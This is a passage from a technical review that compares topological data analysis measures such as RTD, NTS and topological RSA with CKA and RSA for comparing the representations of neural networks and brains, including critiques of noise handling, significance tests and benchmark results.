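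*Recovering the Euclidean Geometry of High-Dimensional Data Under Heterogeneous Noise* (2025) distinguishes noise that is about equal across points from noise that varies between them. Equal noise increases every squared distance by nearly the same constant, which is enough to shorten the bars but leaves the order of the distances, and therefore Spearman RSA, unchanged. With unequal noise, the increase differs from pair to pair, and a very noisy point appears far from every other point. The order of the distances can then reflect the noise more than the shape.

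How far these results apply to a trained network depends on what counts as noise. A network normally gives the same activations for the same input, so the equivalent of noise is everything else that varies between inputs. If a researcher is looking for a ring in the activations for weekday names, this includes the rest of each sentence. If that variation spreads over hundreds of directions, it can hide the ring just as Gaussian noise does. Averaging each weekday's activations over many sentences reduces the problem but also discards the spread around each average, which may have structure of its own.

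### Reducing dimensions, or changing the distance

Analysts often reduce the number of dimensions first with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of largest variance. *Topological Steering* (2026) reduces activations from Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, from 4,096 coordinates to 32 by default, on the grounds that computing persistent homology in 4,096 dimensions would take too long. Removing noise is a better reason to use PCA than saving time. The Vietoris-Rips calculation uses only the distance matrix, so the number of coordinates affects only the time needed to compute that matrix, which is short.

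PCA removes noise reliably only if the analyst knows how many components to keep. Damrich and colleagues found that it worked about as well as their best methods on the simple circle, but did worse on two linked circles and on a circle pinched almost into a figure of eight. Keeping too many or too few components also made the results worse. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that a normalised form of PCA keeps the error in the barcode bounded as the dimension grows. That error can still be large, however, and their proof shows that noise mainly determines the retained components in that limit. PCA would also remove a ring that lies in directions of low variance.

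Another approach changes the distance. Join each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours and imagine a walker who moves along these links at random. The diffusion distance between points $i$ and $j$ compares where walkers from each are likely to be after $t$ steps:

$$d_{ij}(t)=\sqrt{\mathrm{vol}(G)}\;\big\lVert (P^t_{i,:}-P^t_{j,:})\,D^{-1/2}\big\rVert .$$

Here $P$ holds the probabilities of a single step, $P^t_{i,:}$ is the distribution after $t$ steps from $i$, $D$ lists the number of links at each point, and $\mathrm{vol}(G)$ is the sum of those numbers. A related measure, effective resistance, uses the average time a walker takes to get from $i$ to $j$ and back, with a correction for large graphs. Both are called spectral distances because the eigenvectors of the graph's matrix determine them. A stray link across the circle changes them little because few walks use it. Shortest-path distance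 is more sensitive, because one such link can create a shortcut through the hole.

In 50 dimensions, spectral distances gave nearly perfect scores on the circle up to a noise level of about 0.3. They worked in more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance before failing. They also did well on real biological data with known loops. In gene-activity measurements from malaria parasites, which should contain two cycles, both spectral distances found them, but correlation distance did not.

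The torus was an exception. With 1,000 points on a torus of ring radius 2 and tube radius 1, effective resistance was only about as good as Euclidean distance, and diffusion distance was worse. This torus has more than six times the area of a sphere of radius 1, so the same number of points covers it much more thinly. A denser sample restored the advantage of spectral distances. The results are somewhat favourable to every adjustable method, because Damrich and colleagues report the best setting for each dataset, and choosing it requires knowing the true shape. However, they tried only a few settings for the spectral distances and found that the choice mattered little.

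A loop found with a spectral distance is a property of the network of neighbours, which depends on $k$ and on how densely the inputs sample each region. It therefore isn't equivalent to a loop found with Euclidean distance. Reporting results for both distances, along with cosine or correlation distance, shows whether the loop depends on the choice of distance. Disagreement between the distances doesn't prove that the loop is false, as the malaria data show, but it needs an explanation.

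### When a few coordinates dominate

Euclidean distance can also be dominated by a few activation coordinates, which may vary much more than the rest. Suppose that 4,095 coordinates each have standard deviation 1 and one has standard deviation 100. On average, the ordinary coordinates together contribute 8,190 to the squared distance between two inputs, and the large one contributes 20,000, or 71 per cent of the total. The barcode then mostly describes how inputs spread along that coordinate. If the coordinate is large for only a handful of inputs, those inputs become outliers or a separate cluster.

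A coordinate that is large but barely varies is a problem for cosine similarity, which depends on where the origin is, but not for Euclidean distance.

*Characterization of topological structures in different neural network architectures* (Świder, 2024), a thesis on image classifiers, rescaled each activation vector to mean zero and variance one. This puts layers on a common scale, but a coordinate that dominated a vector still dominates it afterwards. To limit its influence, an analyst can divide each coordinate by its standard deviation across inputs, or leave out the largest coordinates and see whether the loop remains. However, dividing gives coordinates that contain only noise the same weight as informative ones.

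Unusual inputs are a separate problem from unusual coordinates. *Torsion in Persistent Homology and Neural Networks* (2025) notes the common criticism that individual outliers can greatly change the Betti numbers. In tests by Damrich and colleagues, adding 50 outliers to 1,000 points made the ring harder to detect in two dimensions. In 50 dimensions, where outliers rarely land inside the ring, even 200 had little effect on detection with Euclidean distance. Świder also found that removing outliers from real activations had little effect. For most layers, noise spread over many dimensions is probably a bigger problem than outliers.

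### Testing whether a loop is real

Many analysts treat long bars as signal and short ones as noise, a convention described in *MaxTDA* (2025), a paper on statistical inference for the longest bar. One attempt to define "long" uses a bootstrap threshold. The analyst draws a new sample of $n$ points from the original $n$ with replacement, computes its barcode, and measures the bottleneck distance to the original barcode. After many repetitions, the analyst sets $q$ to the value that 90 or 95 per cent of these distances fall below. Deleting a bar counts as half its length in bottleneck distance, so the analyst keeps only bars longer than $2q$.

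The threshold can remove almost every loop. In the brain recordings analysed in *The topology of representational geometry*, a threshold based on 30 resamples and a 10 per cent error rate reduced the number of loops per barcode from about 276 to an average of 0.1. That is two or three loops in total across the paper's 20 distance matrices, and a 10 per cent error rate could produce about two barcodes with a false loop by chance. The test is therefore weak evidence for any one of the surviving loops.

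Sampling with replacement also biases the barcode. It repeats some points and omits others, so a resample of 1,000 points contains only about 632 different ones, and its barcode is that of a sparser cloud. More fundamentally, the bootstrap tests whether a bar would survive in a new sample from the same source, but it doesn't show how long a bar could be expected from a cloud without a ring.

Random reference clouds address that second question. Kalinowski (2026), in *Calibrated Persistent Homology Tests for High-dimensional Collapse Detection*, uses them to set cutoffs for detecting when a cloud that should spread evenly has collapsed towards a lower-dimensional set. For a suspected loop in a layer, a natural reference is a Gaussian cloud with the same number of points and the same covariance as the activations. The analyst generates $B$ such clouds, records the longest $H_1$ bar in each,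 and counts the number $m$ that equal or exceed the observed bar. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{1+m}{1+B}.$$

Matching the covariance matters because a stretched cloud and a round one produce chance loops of different lengths. But a Gaussian cloud has no clusters, so a longer bar in the activations doesn't prove that they form a continuous ring. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square also produce a long bar. The analyst should check which inputs lie on the loop and whether they fill the gaps between clusters.

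That check can expose false positives that a count would miss. Damrich and colleagues analyzed a very noisy circle using a distance that exaggerates large gaps. In nine of ten runs, the barcode seemed to show exactly one prominent loop, the correct number. But in eight of those nine, the points that formed the loop clearly didn't follow the circle.

Shuffling the names of the inputs can show whether the weekdays follow calendar order round the loop more closely than random names would. It can't show whether the loop exists, because a barcode doesn't depend on the names. To test that, an analyst can shuffle each coordinate separately across inputs, which keeps the values of every unit but destroys the relations between units, including their covariance. This test is easier to pass than one against the matched Gaussian cloud, which keeps the covariance.

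Subsampling checks whether a result depends on particular inputs or on their number. Świder concludes that researchers should compare only point clouds with equal numbers of points. Cycle matching is a more demanding version that checks whether the same loop appears in different resamples. Damrich and colleagues applied it to their circle in 50 dimensions and found that, with Euclidean distance and noise above 0.1, the loop that recurred most consistently was never the true one. They used only three resamples because the method was slow, so the evidence is limited, but it shows that a loop can recur without belonging to the underlying shape.

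### Computing time and sample size

The number of simplices in a full Vietoris-Rips complex grows exponentially with the number of points, as *Denoising data reduction algorithm for Topological Data Analysis* (2026) points out. Stopping at loops or voids makes the calculation feasible but not always cheap. Damrich and colleagues report these times on a single processor core, using Euclidean distance and a fast program called Ripser:

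| Cloud | Points | Features computed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 1,000 | loops | 12 seconds |
| Circle | 2,000 | loops | 117 seconds |
| Sphere | 1,000 | loops | 1.3 seconds |
| Sphere | 1,000 | loops and voids | 78 minutes |
| Noisy sphere | 1,000 | loops and voids | 4.3 minutes |

Computing the distances took less than a tenth of a second in each case. The known upper bound on the time to find features in $n$ points grows as $n^6$ for loops and $n^9$ for voids, so doubling the number of points could multiply the time by 64 for loops and 512 for voids. For the circle, the time increased about tenfold.

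These times help explain why about 1,000 points is a common choice. Damrich and colleagues cut their larger biological datasets to that size. *The topology of representational geometry* suggests an informal minimum of 20 points. Twenty evenly spaced points show a clean ring of radius 1 well, with a bar from 0.31 to 1.78. On a torus with ring radius 1 and tube radius 0.5, however, 20 points would lie about 1 apart. The loop around the tube would usually never form, because it ends at 0.87 even in a dense sample.

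Thinning a large point cloud saves time, but *Denoising data reduction algorithm for Topological Data Analysis* observes that existing methods keep noise along with the signal. Its own method divides the space into cubes of side $\delta$. Under a particular model of background noise, the error in the barcode is, with high probability, at most $\sqrt m\,\delta$, the diagonal of a cube in $m$ dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions this bound is $64\delta$, which is too loose to be much use for raw activations.

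The controls multiply the computing time. At the run times above, processing 99 reference clouds for one layer would take about 20 minutes for loops, but more than five days for voids if each cloud took as long as the clean sphere.

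## Topological scores compared with CKA and RSA on trained networks

A newer family of topological scores takes into account which input each point represents, which a comparison of two barcodes does not. Like RSA, these scores start from two distance matrices whose rows represent the same inputs in the same order, but they measure whether the same inputs join the same clusters at the same thresholds. Their inventors have tested them mainly against CKA.

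### Representation Topology Divergence and its variants

Serguei Barannikov and colleagues introduced Representation Topology Divergence (RTD) in 2021. Let $w$ and $\tilde w$ be the distance matrices of two representations of the same inputs, each divided by its 90th percentile to make the scales comparable. The matrix $\min(w,\tilde w)$ holds the smaller of the two distances for each pair of inputs. At any distance threshold, each matrix defines a graph that connects the pairs within that threshold, and the graph of $\min(w,\tilde w)$ contains every edge found in either representation's graph. RTD measures how the topology of this combined graph differs from that of the graph of $w$ alone.

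The calculation uses a larger matrix, which describes $2n+1$ points:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix} w & (w^{+})^{\top} & 0\\ w^{+} & \min(w,\tilde w) & \infty\\ 0 & \infty & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

Here $w^{+}$ is $w$ with every entry above the diagonal replaced by infinity. The matrix contains one copy of the inputs with distances $w$, another copy with the combined distances, and one extra point. The two copies of each input are at distance 0 from each other. The extra point is at distance 0 from everything in the $w$ copy and never connects directly to the other copy. It therefore fills every hole in the $w$ copy, leaving only the structure that the combined graph adds.

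Suppose that two clusters are separate in $w$ but joined in the combined graph. A path can then run from the extra point into one cluster, cross to the other cluster through the combined copy, and return to the extra point. A disagreement about clusters thus becomes a loop in the enlarged complex, which is why RTD uses the $H_1$ barcode of $M$. The number of bars present at threshold $t$ is

$$\beta_0^{w}(t)-\beta_0^{\min}(t)+\ell(t).$$

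The difference between the Betti numbers counts the merges that have happened in the combined graph but not yet in $w$. The term $\ell(t)$ counts the independent loops in the combined complex that don't come from $w$. Such a loop can mix edges that are short only in one representation with edges that are short only in the other, so it may not be a loop in either.

RTD is the total length of the bars. In their survey, Klabunde and colleagues give the default as an average over ten random subsets of 500 inputs. Researchers usually also average over the two directions, because exchanging $w$ and $\tilde w$ changes the result.

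Tulchinskii, Voronkova and colleagues (2025), in *RTD-Lite*, a paper whose authors include three of RTD's four inventors, drop the loop term. What remains is a difference between two minimum spanning trees. If $L(w)$ is the total length of the tree for $w$, then

$$\text{RTD-lite}(w,\tilde w)=L(w)-L(\min(w,\tilde w)).$$

RTD-lite is much faster. On activations for 50,000 images, it took 3.75 minutes, while RTD ran out of memory. CKA took 36 minutes, but the neuron-by-neuron form of linear CKA would be far quicker because it needs no table of image pairs.

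In *Symmetric Divergence and Normalized Similarity*, Wang and Hu (2026) remove the dependence on direction with a symmetric divergence, SRTD. It compares the combined graph with the graph of $\max(w,\tilde w)$, which has an edge only where both representations have one. Its light version is $L(\max(w,\tilde w))-L(\min(w,\tilde w))$.

All of these scores have no upper limit and tend to grow with the number of inputs, so a value of 20 means little on its own. A few long bars can also dominate the total. Wang and Hu therefore propose a second measure, Normalized Topological Similarity (NTS), which lies between −1 and 1. It uses the merge time of two inputs, the lowest threshold at which they belong to the same cluster. This equals the longest link on the path between them in the minimum spanning tree:

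$$m_w(i,j)=\max_{e\,\in\,\mathrm{path}(i,j)} w_e .$$

NTS uses only the pairs linked in at least one of the two trees. The NTS-M version is the Spearman correlation between these pairs' merge times in the two representations, and the NTS-E version uses their direct distances instead.

### Four points and their merge order

Suppose a network places four inputs, a, b, c and d, on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7. Inputs a and b merge at threshold 1, c joins them at 2, and d joins at 4. A second network places them at 0, 1, −2 and 5. The same groups form at the same thresholds, but c joins through a rather than b, and d through b rather than c.

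Together, the two trees contain five different pairs: ab, bc, cd, ac and bd. Their merge times are 1, 2, 4, 2 and 4 in both representations, so NTS-M is exactly 1. Their direct distances are 1, 2, 4, 3 and 6 in one representation and 1, 3, 7, 2 and 4 in the other, so NTS-E is 0.80.

A third network uses the positions of the first but swaps b and d, so a merges with d first and b merges last. The table compares the second and third networks with the first, using distances without rescaling.

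| Arrangement compared with the first | RTD-lite | SRTD-lite | NTS-M | NTS-E | RSA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same merges through different neighbours | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| b and d exchanged | 3 | 7 | −0.89 | −1 | −0.66 | 0.06 |

All three networks have the same $H_0$ barcode, with finite bars ending at 1, 2 and 4, but the paired scores detect the exchange of b and d. RTD-lite and the full RTD are both 0 between the first two networks, even though CKA is only 0.48. A zero therefore means only that the representations share the structure that the score measures, and their geometry can still differ. The choice between a CKA of 0.48 and an NTS-M of 1 depends on whether it matters which member of a cluster a new input lies next to.

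### One cloud split into twelve clusters

The main synthetic test starts with 300 points from a two-dimensional normal distribution. The experimenters divide the points into 2 to 12 clusters, move them onto a circle of radius 10, and compare each result with the original cloud. They expect the similarity score from a good measure to fall as the number of clusters grows.

Tulchinskii and colleagues found that CKA varied erratically, while RTD changed steadily. Wang and Hu repeated the test and described CKA as largely insensitive to the number of clusters. RSA on the full distance matrices behaved much like CKA. SRTD and NTS followed the expected trend, but RTD-lite showed the opposite trend, giving a smaller divergence for more clusters.

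The expected trend already favours topology. If points are assigned to groups at random, the CKA formula gives an average of only about 0.02 to 0.03 between the original cloud and any of the split ones. Splitting the cloud into two clusters destroys nearly all of the original arrangement, so CKA has almost no room to fall as more clusters are added. Its low value does not indicate the number of clusters, but it reasonably describes how little the two geometries share.

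Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that RTD-lite behaves this way because many clusters on a circle begin to resemble a single cluster. Wang and Hu take the result as evidence that a robust divergence needs the matrix of larger distances. A rough calculation suggests that the rescaling is the cause instead. For a cloud with variance 1 in each direction, the 90th percentile of the distances is about 3 before the split and about 20 afterwards. Dividing by these values makes neighbours within the split clusters much closer together than neighbours in the original cloud, and RTD-lite mostly measures that difference.

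With more clusters, each one has fewer points spread over the same area, so neighbours within it lie farther apart and the difference from the original cloud shrinks. RTD-lite averaged over both directions should fall from about 7 for two clusters to about 5 for twelve, based on the standard approximation for the length of a minimum spanning tree of random points. The gaps between clusters contribute less than a tenth of either value. The same calculation predicts a difference between the two directions of roughly 13 for two clusters and 8 for twelve, and Wang and Hu report 13.1 and 7.7 for RTD.

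SRTD-lite rises largely for the same reason, because thinner clusters lengthen the tree of the larger distances. Its correct trend is therefore weak evidence that it detects the number of clusters. The full RTD contains the same cluster term as RTD-lite but avoids its inverted trend, so the loop term must account for the difference. This is a rare case in which loops affect one of these scores, but the loops are in the combined complex of two clouds and don't show that either cloud contains a ring.

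Another test by Tulchinskii and colleagues moves 500 points from one circle onto as many as five concentric rings. RTD and RTD-lite track the change, but CKA does not. RTD-lite has no loop term, so it succeeds by detecting the rings as separate clusters.

Both groups also compared two-dimensional UMAP maps of the MNIST handwritten digits. One UMAP setting controls how many neighbours of each point the program considers, which determines whether the map emphasises small clusters or the overall layout. As the difference in this setting between two maps grew, the topological scores changed smoothly, but CKA did not, and RSA again behaved like CKA. The maps come from real images, but UMAP builds them from neighbour graphs, which favours any measure of how neighbours connect.

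### Layers of image networks

If two networks differ only in their random initialization, a good measure should find that each layer in one most resembles the same layer in the other. Tulchinskii and colleagues tested this on ten copies of an image network trained on CIFAR-10. RTD and RTD-lite picked the matching layer 98 per cent of the time, and CKA 96 per cent. The difference is small and was reported without a margin of error, so it is little evidence that topological scores detect something CKA misses.

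Wang and Hu trained ten small image networks from different random starting points. Each network had eight convolutional layers followed by a pooling layer and reached over 89 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They compared all the layers using activations for 5,000 test images and averaged the results over all 45 pairs of networks. With CKA, RSA and both versions of NTS, similarity fell smoothly as the distance between layers increased.

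The exception was the final pooling layer, where NTS and the RTD family showed a sharp break and CKA and RSA did not. Pooling averages each channel across the image, which in these networks reduces 2,304 numbers per image to 64 and removes information about position. This can change which images are nearest neighbours while keeping the broad arrangement of the classes, which would explain why scores that average over all pairs barely change.

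On this test, NTS detects the pooling layer better than plain RSA does. It is less clear whether missing this layer is a fault. The architecture changes there, but Wang and Hu don't test whether the change in neighbours affects the network's predictions. A measure that shows continuity across the layer may correctly reflect the information the classifier uses.

The RTD family did worse elsewhere. Its scores sometimes placed an early layer closer than a middle layer to the last layer. Wang and Hu attribute this to the lack of normalisation and the arbitrary choice of the 90th percentile. A topological score can therefore identify the matching layer, as in the earlier experiment, and still put the remaining layers in an implausible order. The full RTD was also so slow that they computed it on only 500 images.

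### Seventeen language models

Wang and Hu also compared 17 language models, including Llama, Qwen, InternLM, Baichuan and Mistral models. They sampled 1,000 question-and-answer texts from TruthfulQA, which contains questions that people often answer wrongly, and ran a parallel analysis on ToxiGen, a set of toxic and harmless statements. They represented each text by the activation of its last token.

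Heatmaps of NTS scores between every pair of layers within a model looked alike for models from the same family. CKA gave a similarly consistent pattern only for InternLM, and in some other families nearly all its scores were high. The heatmaps are suggestive, but they don't provide an error rate for assigning a model to its family.

The comparison between models used the sixth layer. Most CKA scores for pairs without a Llama model were above 0.8, which made families hard to tell apart, while NTS scores were more spread out. CKA also gave a low similarity between the Qwen2.5 family and a distilled DeepSeek model derived from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while NTS-E gave them a high similarity.

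This is the most striking success for NTS, but several choices weaken it as evidence. Wang and Hu chose the sixth layer because it separated the models best. They also standardised the activations to mean zero and variance one before computing NTS, but don't mention doing so for CKA. Without this step, NTS scores were surprisingly low, especially for Llama models. A few very large coordinates can dominate both distances and inner products, so standardising might have improved CKA too. A natural control would be to compute CKA and RSA on the same standardised activations. Their RSA analysis covers the clusters, the UMAP maps and the image networks but not the language models, so it doesn't show whether RSA would also have missed the parentage.

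The topological divergences didn't all recover the relationship. The total SRTD-lite divergence was 80 between the DeepSeek model and its parent, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but only 47 between two unrelated models, one from InternLM and one from Mistral. SRTD-lite uses minimum spanning trees, so using them isn't enough to recover the relationship as NTS-E did.

The SRTD-lite bars were still useful for finding which inputs the models treated differently. Each bar corresponds to a link between two texts, which a researcher can read. The longest bar for the DeepSeek model and its parent linked two questions about which relatives one may not marry, one about Canada and one about the UK, both with the answer "Parents or grandparents." Another long bar linked unrelated questions that shared the answer "I have no comment." The largest changes in the distance matrix could provide a similar list of text pairs.

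### Choosing pairs or finding loops

NTS doesn't use loops or voids. *HOLE* (2025), a method for visualising activations with persistent homology, also keeps only $H_0$. Good results from either are evidence about clusters and how they merge, but don't show whether loops in activations contain anything useful.

NTS-E is even closer to an ordinary pairwise score. It is RSA with Spearman's correlation, restricted to the pairs in the two minimum spanning trees, so topology affects only which pairs are included. For 1,000 inputs, the trees contain at most 1,998 of the 499,500 pairs, or 0.4 per cent. For the 5,000 images used with the small networks, they contain at most 0.08 per cent.

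The selected pairs are mostly local. If no two distances are equal, a minimum spanning tree links every input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. NTS-E is therefore much more sensitive than RSA to which inputs are close together. Two representations may have similar distances between broad groups but different close neighbours, which can explain the break in NTS-E at the pooling layer and its wider spread of scores for language models.

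A stronger test would compare NTS-E with RSA restricted to each input's few nearest neighbours, or to an equal number of the shortest distances. If these simpler scores did as well, the advantage of NTS-E would come from looking at local pairs. If NTS-E still did better, a plausible reason would be that it includes the links that join clusters, which a nearest-neighbour list can omit. NTS-M is more plausibly a measure of topology than NTS-E, because merge times depend on whole paths through the tree.

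### The ReSi benchmark

The tests above come from papers that were also proposing their own measures. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) is a more independent comparison of 24 measures across 14 network architectures and seven datasets. It includes two topological measures, RTD and IMD. IMD compares the shapes of two clouds without using the correspondence between inputs. NTS is more recent and isn't included.

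The benchmark has six tests. Two check whether models with less similar representations differ more in accuracy or in individual predictions. Three check whether a measure can separate groups of models by how they were trained: on partly random labels, on data with artificial shortcuts, or on altered versions of the inputs. The last checks whether similarity decreases with the distance between two layers of the same network.

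Measures that align two representations, compare their similarity matrices or compare nearest neighbours generally did better than the topological ones, but no measure ranked first in every case. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks, which process data such as links between papers or users.

The results for three networks show where RTD did well. Each cell lists the results for GraphSAGE (a graph network), BERT (a language model) and ResNet18 (an image network), in that order. The rows on accuracy, predictions and layer order give correlations. The other rows show how well the score separates groups of models, where 1 is the best possible value.

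| Test | RTD | CKA | RSA | Neighbour overlap (Jaccard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in accuracy | 0.13 / 0.05 / 0.09 | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 | 0.32 / −0.23 / 0.06 | 0.28 / 0.17 / −0.11 |
| Difference in predictions | −0.14 / 0.33 / −0.18 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 | 0.63 / 0.44 / 0.12 | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.36 |
| Random labels | 0.59 / 0.27 / 1.00 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 | 0.42 / 0.48 / 0.75 | 0.43 / 0.35 / 1.00 |
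| Shortcuts | 1.00 / 0.39 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 0.64 / 1.00 |
| Altered inputs in training | 1.00 / 0.38 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.61 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.39 / 0.79 |
| Layer order | 0.98 / 0.39 / 0.97 | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 | 0.99 / 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.97 / 0.96 / 0.55 |

RTD scored higher than CKA in five of these 18 comparisons, the same in three and lower in ten. The counts against RSA are the same. RTD perfectly separated the graph networks by how their training data had been altered, which neither CKA nor RSA did. Its main weakness was on the language model, where it ordered the layers much less accurately than either of them.

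RTD ordered ResNet18's layers as well as RSA did, with a correlation of 0.97, so the erratic layer order that Wang and Hu found isn't a general property of RTD. It may depend on the architecture or on variation between training runs, since the ResNet18 test compared layers within a single trained network, whereas Wang and Hu compared layers across networks with different random starting points.

RTD's relation to predictions looks weaker than early work suggested. Ballester and colleagues describe an experiment by RTD's inventors in which the score correlated well with how often two image networks made different predictions, but say the relationship needs more study. In the benchmark, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for BERT but slightly negative for the other two networks. CKA's correlation was positive and significant for all three.

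The strong results for neighbour overlap fit the explanation that local pairs gave NTS its advantage. Neighbour overlap counts how many of each input's nearest neighbours are the same in two representations. It uses no topology, yet it was the best overall choice for image models. Neighbour-based measures also did well for graph networks. But for language models, where NTS had its most striking result, Klabunde and colleagues recommend CKA or a related correlation of distances, so the benchmark supports the explanation less there.

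The benchmark is also a limited test of topology. It uses only the last hidden layer, except in the layer-order test, and it doesn't vary the preprocessing, even though preprocessing made a large difference to NTS. None of its tests requires a measure to detect a known loop, so RTD's modest results show that it is a mediocre general-purpose score, but they don't show that the networks lack loops.

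## Brain recordings and image networks analysed with and without topology

Neuroscientists have compared topological methods with RSA on recordings from human and monkey brains and on image networks. One group still compared distance matrices entry by entry, as RSA does, but changed how much each distance counts. Another used barcodes instead.

### Topological RSA

Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, propose topological RSA, which flattens the smallest and largest distances before it compares two matrices. They argue that much of the variation among small distances is measurement noise. Variation among large distances may be a quirk of one individual, because two images that a brain area already separates perfectly gain nothing from lying even farther apart. The method replaces each distance with its rank $d$ within the matrix, scaled to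 run from 0 to 1, and then applies a lower threshold $l$ and an upper threshold $u$:

$$GT_{l,u}(d)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } d\le l\\[2pt] \dfrac{d-l}{u-l} & \text{if } l<d<u\\[2pt] 1 & \text{if } d\ge u\end{cases}$$

With $l=0$ and $u=1$, the transform leaves the ranks unchanged. As the two thresholds approach each other, it approaches a hard cut-off that records only which inputs are neighbours. Lin and Kriegeskorte compare two transformed matrices by their Euclidean distance. Ranking gives both matrices the same set of values, so this distance depends only on how well the matrices correlate. At $l=0$ and $u=1$ that correlation is Spearman's, which makes ordinary RSA a special case.

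Each transformed entry still describes one pair of inputs, so the method reweights pairs and computes no holes. Suppose six inputs form a ring, with each linked to the next. Removing the link between inputs 6 and 1 opens the ring. If a new link then joins 1 to 3, it completes a triangle, which counts as filled, so no loop remains. If the new link joins 1 to 4 instead, inputs 1 to 4 form a smaller loop. Both graphs differ from the ring in two of the 15 pairs, so topological RSA with a hard cut-off rates them as equally similar to the ring.

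In a variant of the method, each entry is the length of the shortest path between two inputs through the graph of neighbours, so it also depends on the other inputs. Lin and Kriegeskorte demonstrate this with 40 points along a figure of eight. Pulling the crossing slightly apart hardly changes the distances, but it removes a shortcut, which lengthens many of the paths. The variant is therefore much more sensitive to the lost loop, although it compares path lengths and doesn't count loops.

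### Recognising visual areas and network layers

Lin and Kriegeskorte tested the method on functional MRI (fMRI) recordings of eight visual areas in 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places. For each area in one person, the program compared the transformed matrix with the average matrix for each area in the other 23 people and chose the closest. Random guessing would be right one time in eight.

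The most accurate thresholds were $l=0.40$ and $u=0.65$, but many other settings did about as well, including ordinary RSA. Settings close to a hard cut-off and settings close to the full matrix didn't differ significantly in accuracy ($p=0.434$). Both did better than settings that only distinguished very close neighbours from everything else ($p\approx0.005$ in each case). These tests resampled both people and images, so they assess whether a difference would hold for new people and images.

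Lin and Kriegeskorte conclude that topological RSA matched ordinary RSA while using much less information. Of the 1,891 pairs of images, the best setting turns about 756 into zeros and 662 into ones, and only about 473 keep graded values. But the transformed matrix is still very similar to the one it came from. If the ranks are evenly spread, one can calculate the correlation between the original and transformed entries directly:

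| Lower and upper thresholds | Pairs with graded values | Correlation with the original ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 (ordinary RSA) | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.40 and 0.65 | 25% | 0.93 |
| hard cut-off at 0.5 | none | 0.87 |
| hard cut-off at 0.1 | none | 0.52 |

A method whose input correlates at 0.93 with the input to ordinary RSA should perform similarly to RSA, whether or not topology matters. The result therefore shows that coarse distances are enough to recognise a visual area, which is a weaker claim than that the area has a characteristic topology. The last row also suggests that very local settings did worse because a cut-off at 0.1 discards most of the variation in the matrix.

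The test on artificial networks had the same design. Lin and Kriegeskorte trained ten copies of a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points, showed each copy the 62 images, and identified every layer by comparing it with the layers of the other nine copies. With little added noise, settings near a hard cut-off and settings near the full matrix again performed similarly. When they added more noise to the distances, the settings near the full matrix did significantly better.

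This is a problem for the method, because resisting noise was one of the main reasons to use it. A likely explanation is that a hard cut-off discards useful information. It treats a distance just above the threshold like a much larger one, and a small error near the threshold can change an entry from 0 to 1, whereas errors in graded distances partly average out over many pairs. Lin and Kriegeskorte report that topology had no advantage in identifying areas or layers, and they say it shouldn't generally replace geometry in RSA.

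### Human and monkey responses to the same images

*The topology of representational geometry* computes holes and introduces representational topology analysis, which compares the barcodes of two distance matrices. It applies this method to one of the best-known results in RSA, from the 2008 paper *Matching categorical object representations in inferior temporal cortex of man and monkey*. Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues used fMRI in four people and electrodes in two monkeys to compare responses to 92 images in the inferior temporal cortex, a brain region involved in recognising objects. RSA showed that the two species arranged the images similarly, with a broad division between animate and inanimate things.

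The topological analysis starts from the average matrix for each species. It resamples the 92 images 100 times with replacement and computes a barcode from each matrix for every resample. It then sums the bottleneck distances between barcodes from the same matrix. If the matrices differ in topology, this total should be smaller than the totals after randomly swapping barcodes between species. Across 1,000 random swaps, the test gave $p<0.001$ for both clusters and loops.

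The RSA finding is compatible with the topological difference, which the paper presents as one that only topology could detect. RSA was used to test for any relationship between the two matrices and topology for any difference, and two matrices can easily be both related and different. A more direct comparison would test whether the RSA correlation between the species is lower than measurement noise alone would make it.

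The small $p$-value is also weak evidence about people and monkeys in general, because every resample comes from the same two average matrices. The test therefore measures variation between sets of images but not between individuals. With enough resamples, even a trivial difference between two fixed matrices becomes significant. Comparing two of the people with the other two would show how often the test finds differences within a species, but the paper reports no such control.

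The recording methods could also produce the difference. fMRI measures the pooled activity of many neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen, while the electrodes recorded individual cells. The distances in this analysis are $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two response patterns. Suppose half the variance in one set of recordings is noise, which halves every correlation. A true correlation of 0.6 would then be measured as 0.3, and the distance between the two patterns would rise from 0.89 to 1.18. The order of the distances wouldn't change, so Spearman RSA would still give a perfect score. But the bars would start and end at different thresholds, so the bottleneck distance would show a difference.

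In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, Di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) identify this dependence on scale as a general problem with bottleneck distance. They show two pairs of barcodes with nearly the same bottleneck distance, although the barcodes in one pair look alike and those in the other don't. They correct for this by rescaling each barcode before comparing it. The human and monkey analysis used the distances without such a correction, so the result could partly reflect how noisy each method was.

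### What the longest loops contain

To interpret the difference, the paper graphed the images at the threshold where each species' longest loop first appears. The human graph connects 81 of the 92 images. Two sparse chains of images link an animate cluster to an inanimate one, completing the loop. The monkey graph connects 54 images, and its loop and a few branches, such as one for hands, extend from a central cluster of monkey and other animal faces. The paper suggests that the monkey loop represents a gradual change in category, while the human loop arises from the distant connections between two clusters.

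Every cloud with loops has a longest one, so its existence needs little explanation. The paper justifies choosing the longest loop by noting that it exceeded the next by about 24 per cent in humans and 15 per cent in monkeys. Gaps of this size are unremarkable, because if chance loops had exponentially distributed lengths, the longest of 50 would typically exceed the second by roughly 30 per cent. The paper warns that noise may determine the order when several loops have similar lengths. The human loop also depends on a few images in the two chains, and removing some of them might break it.

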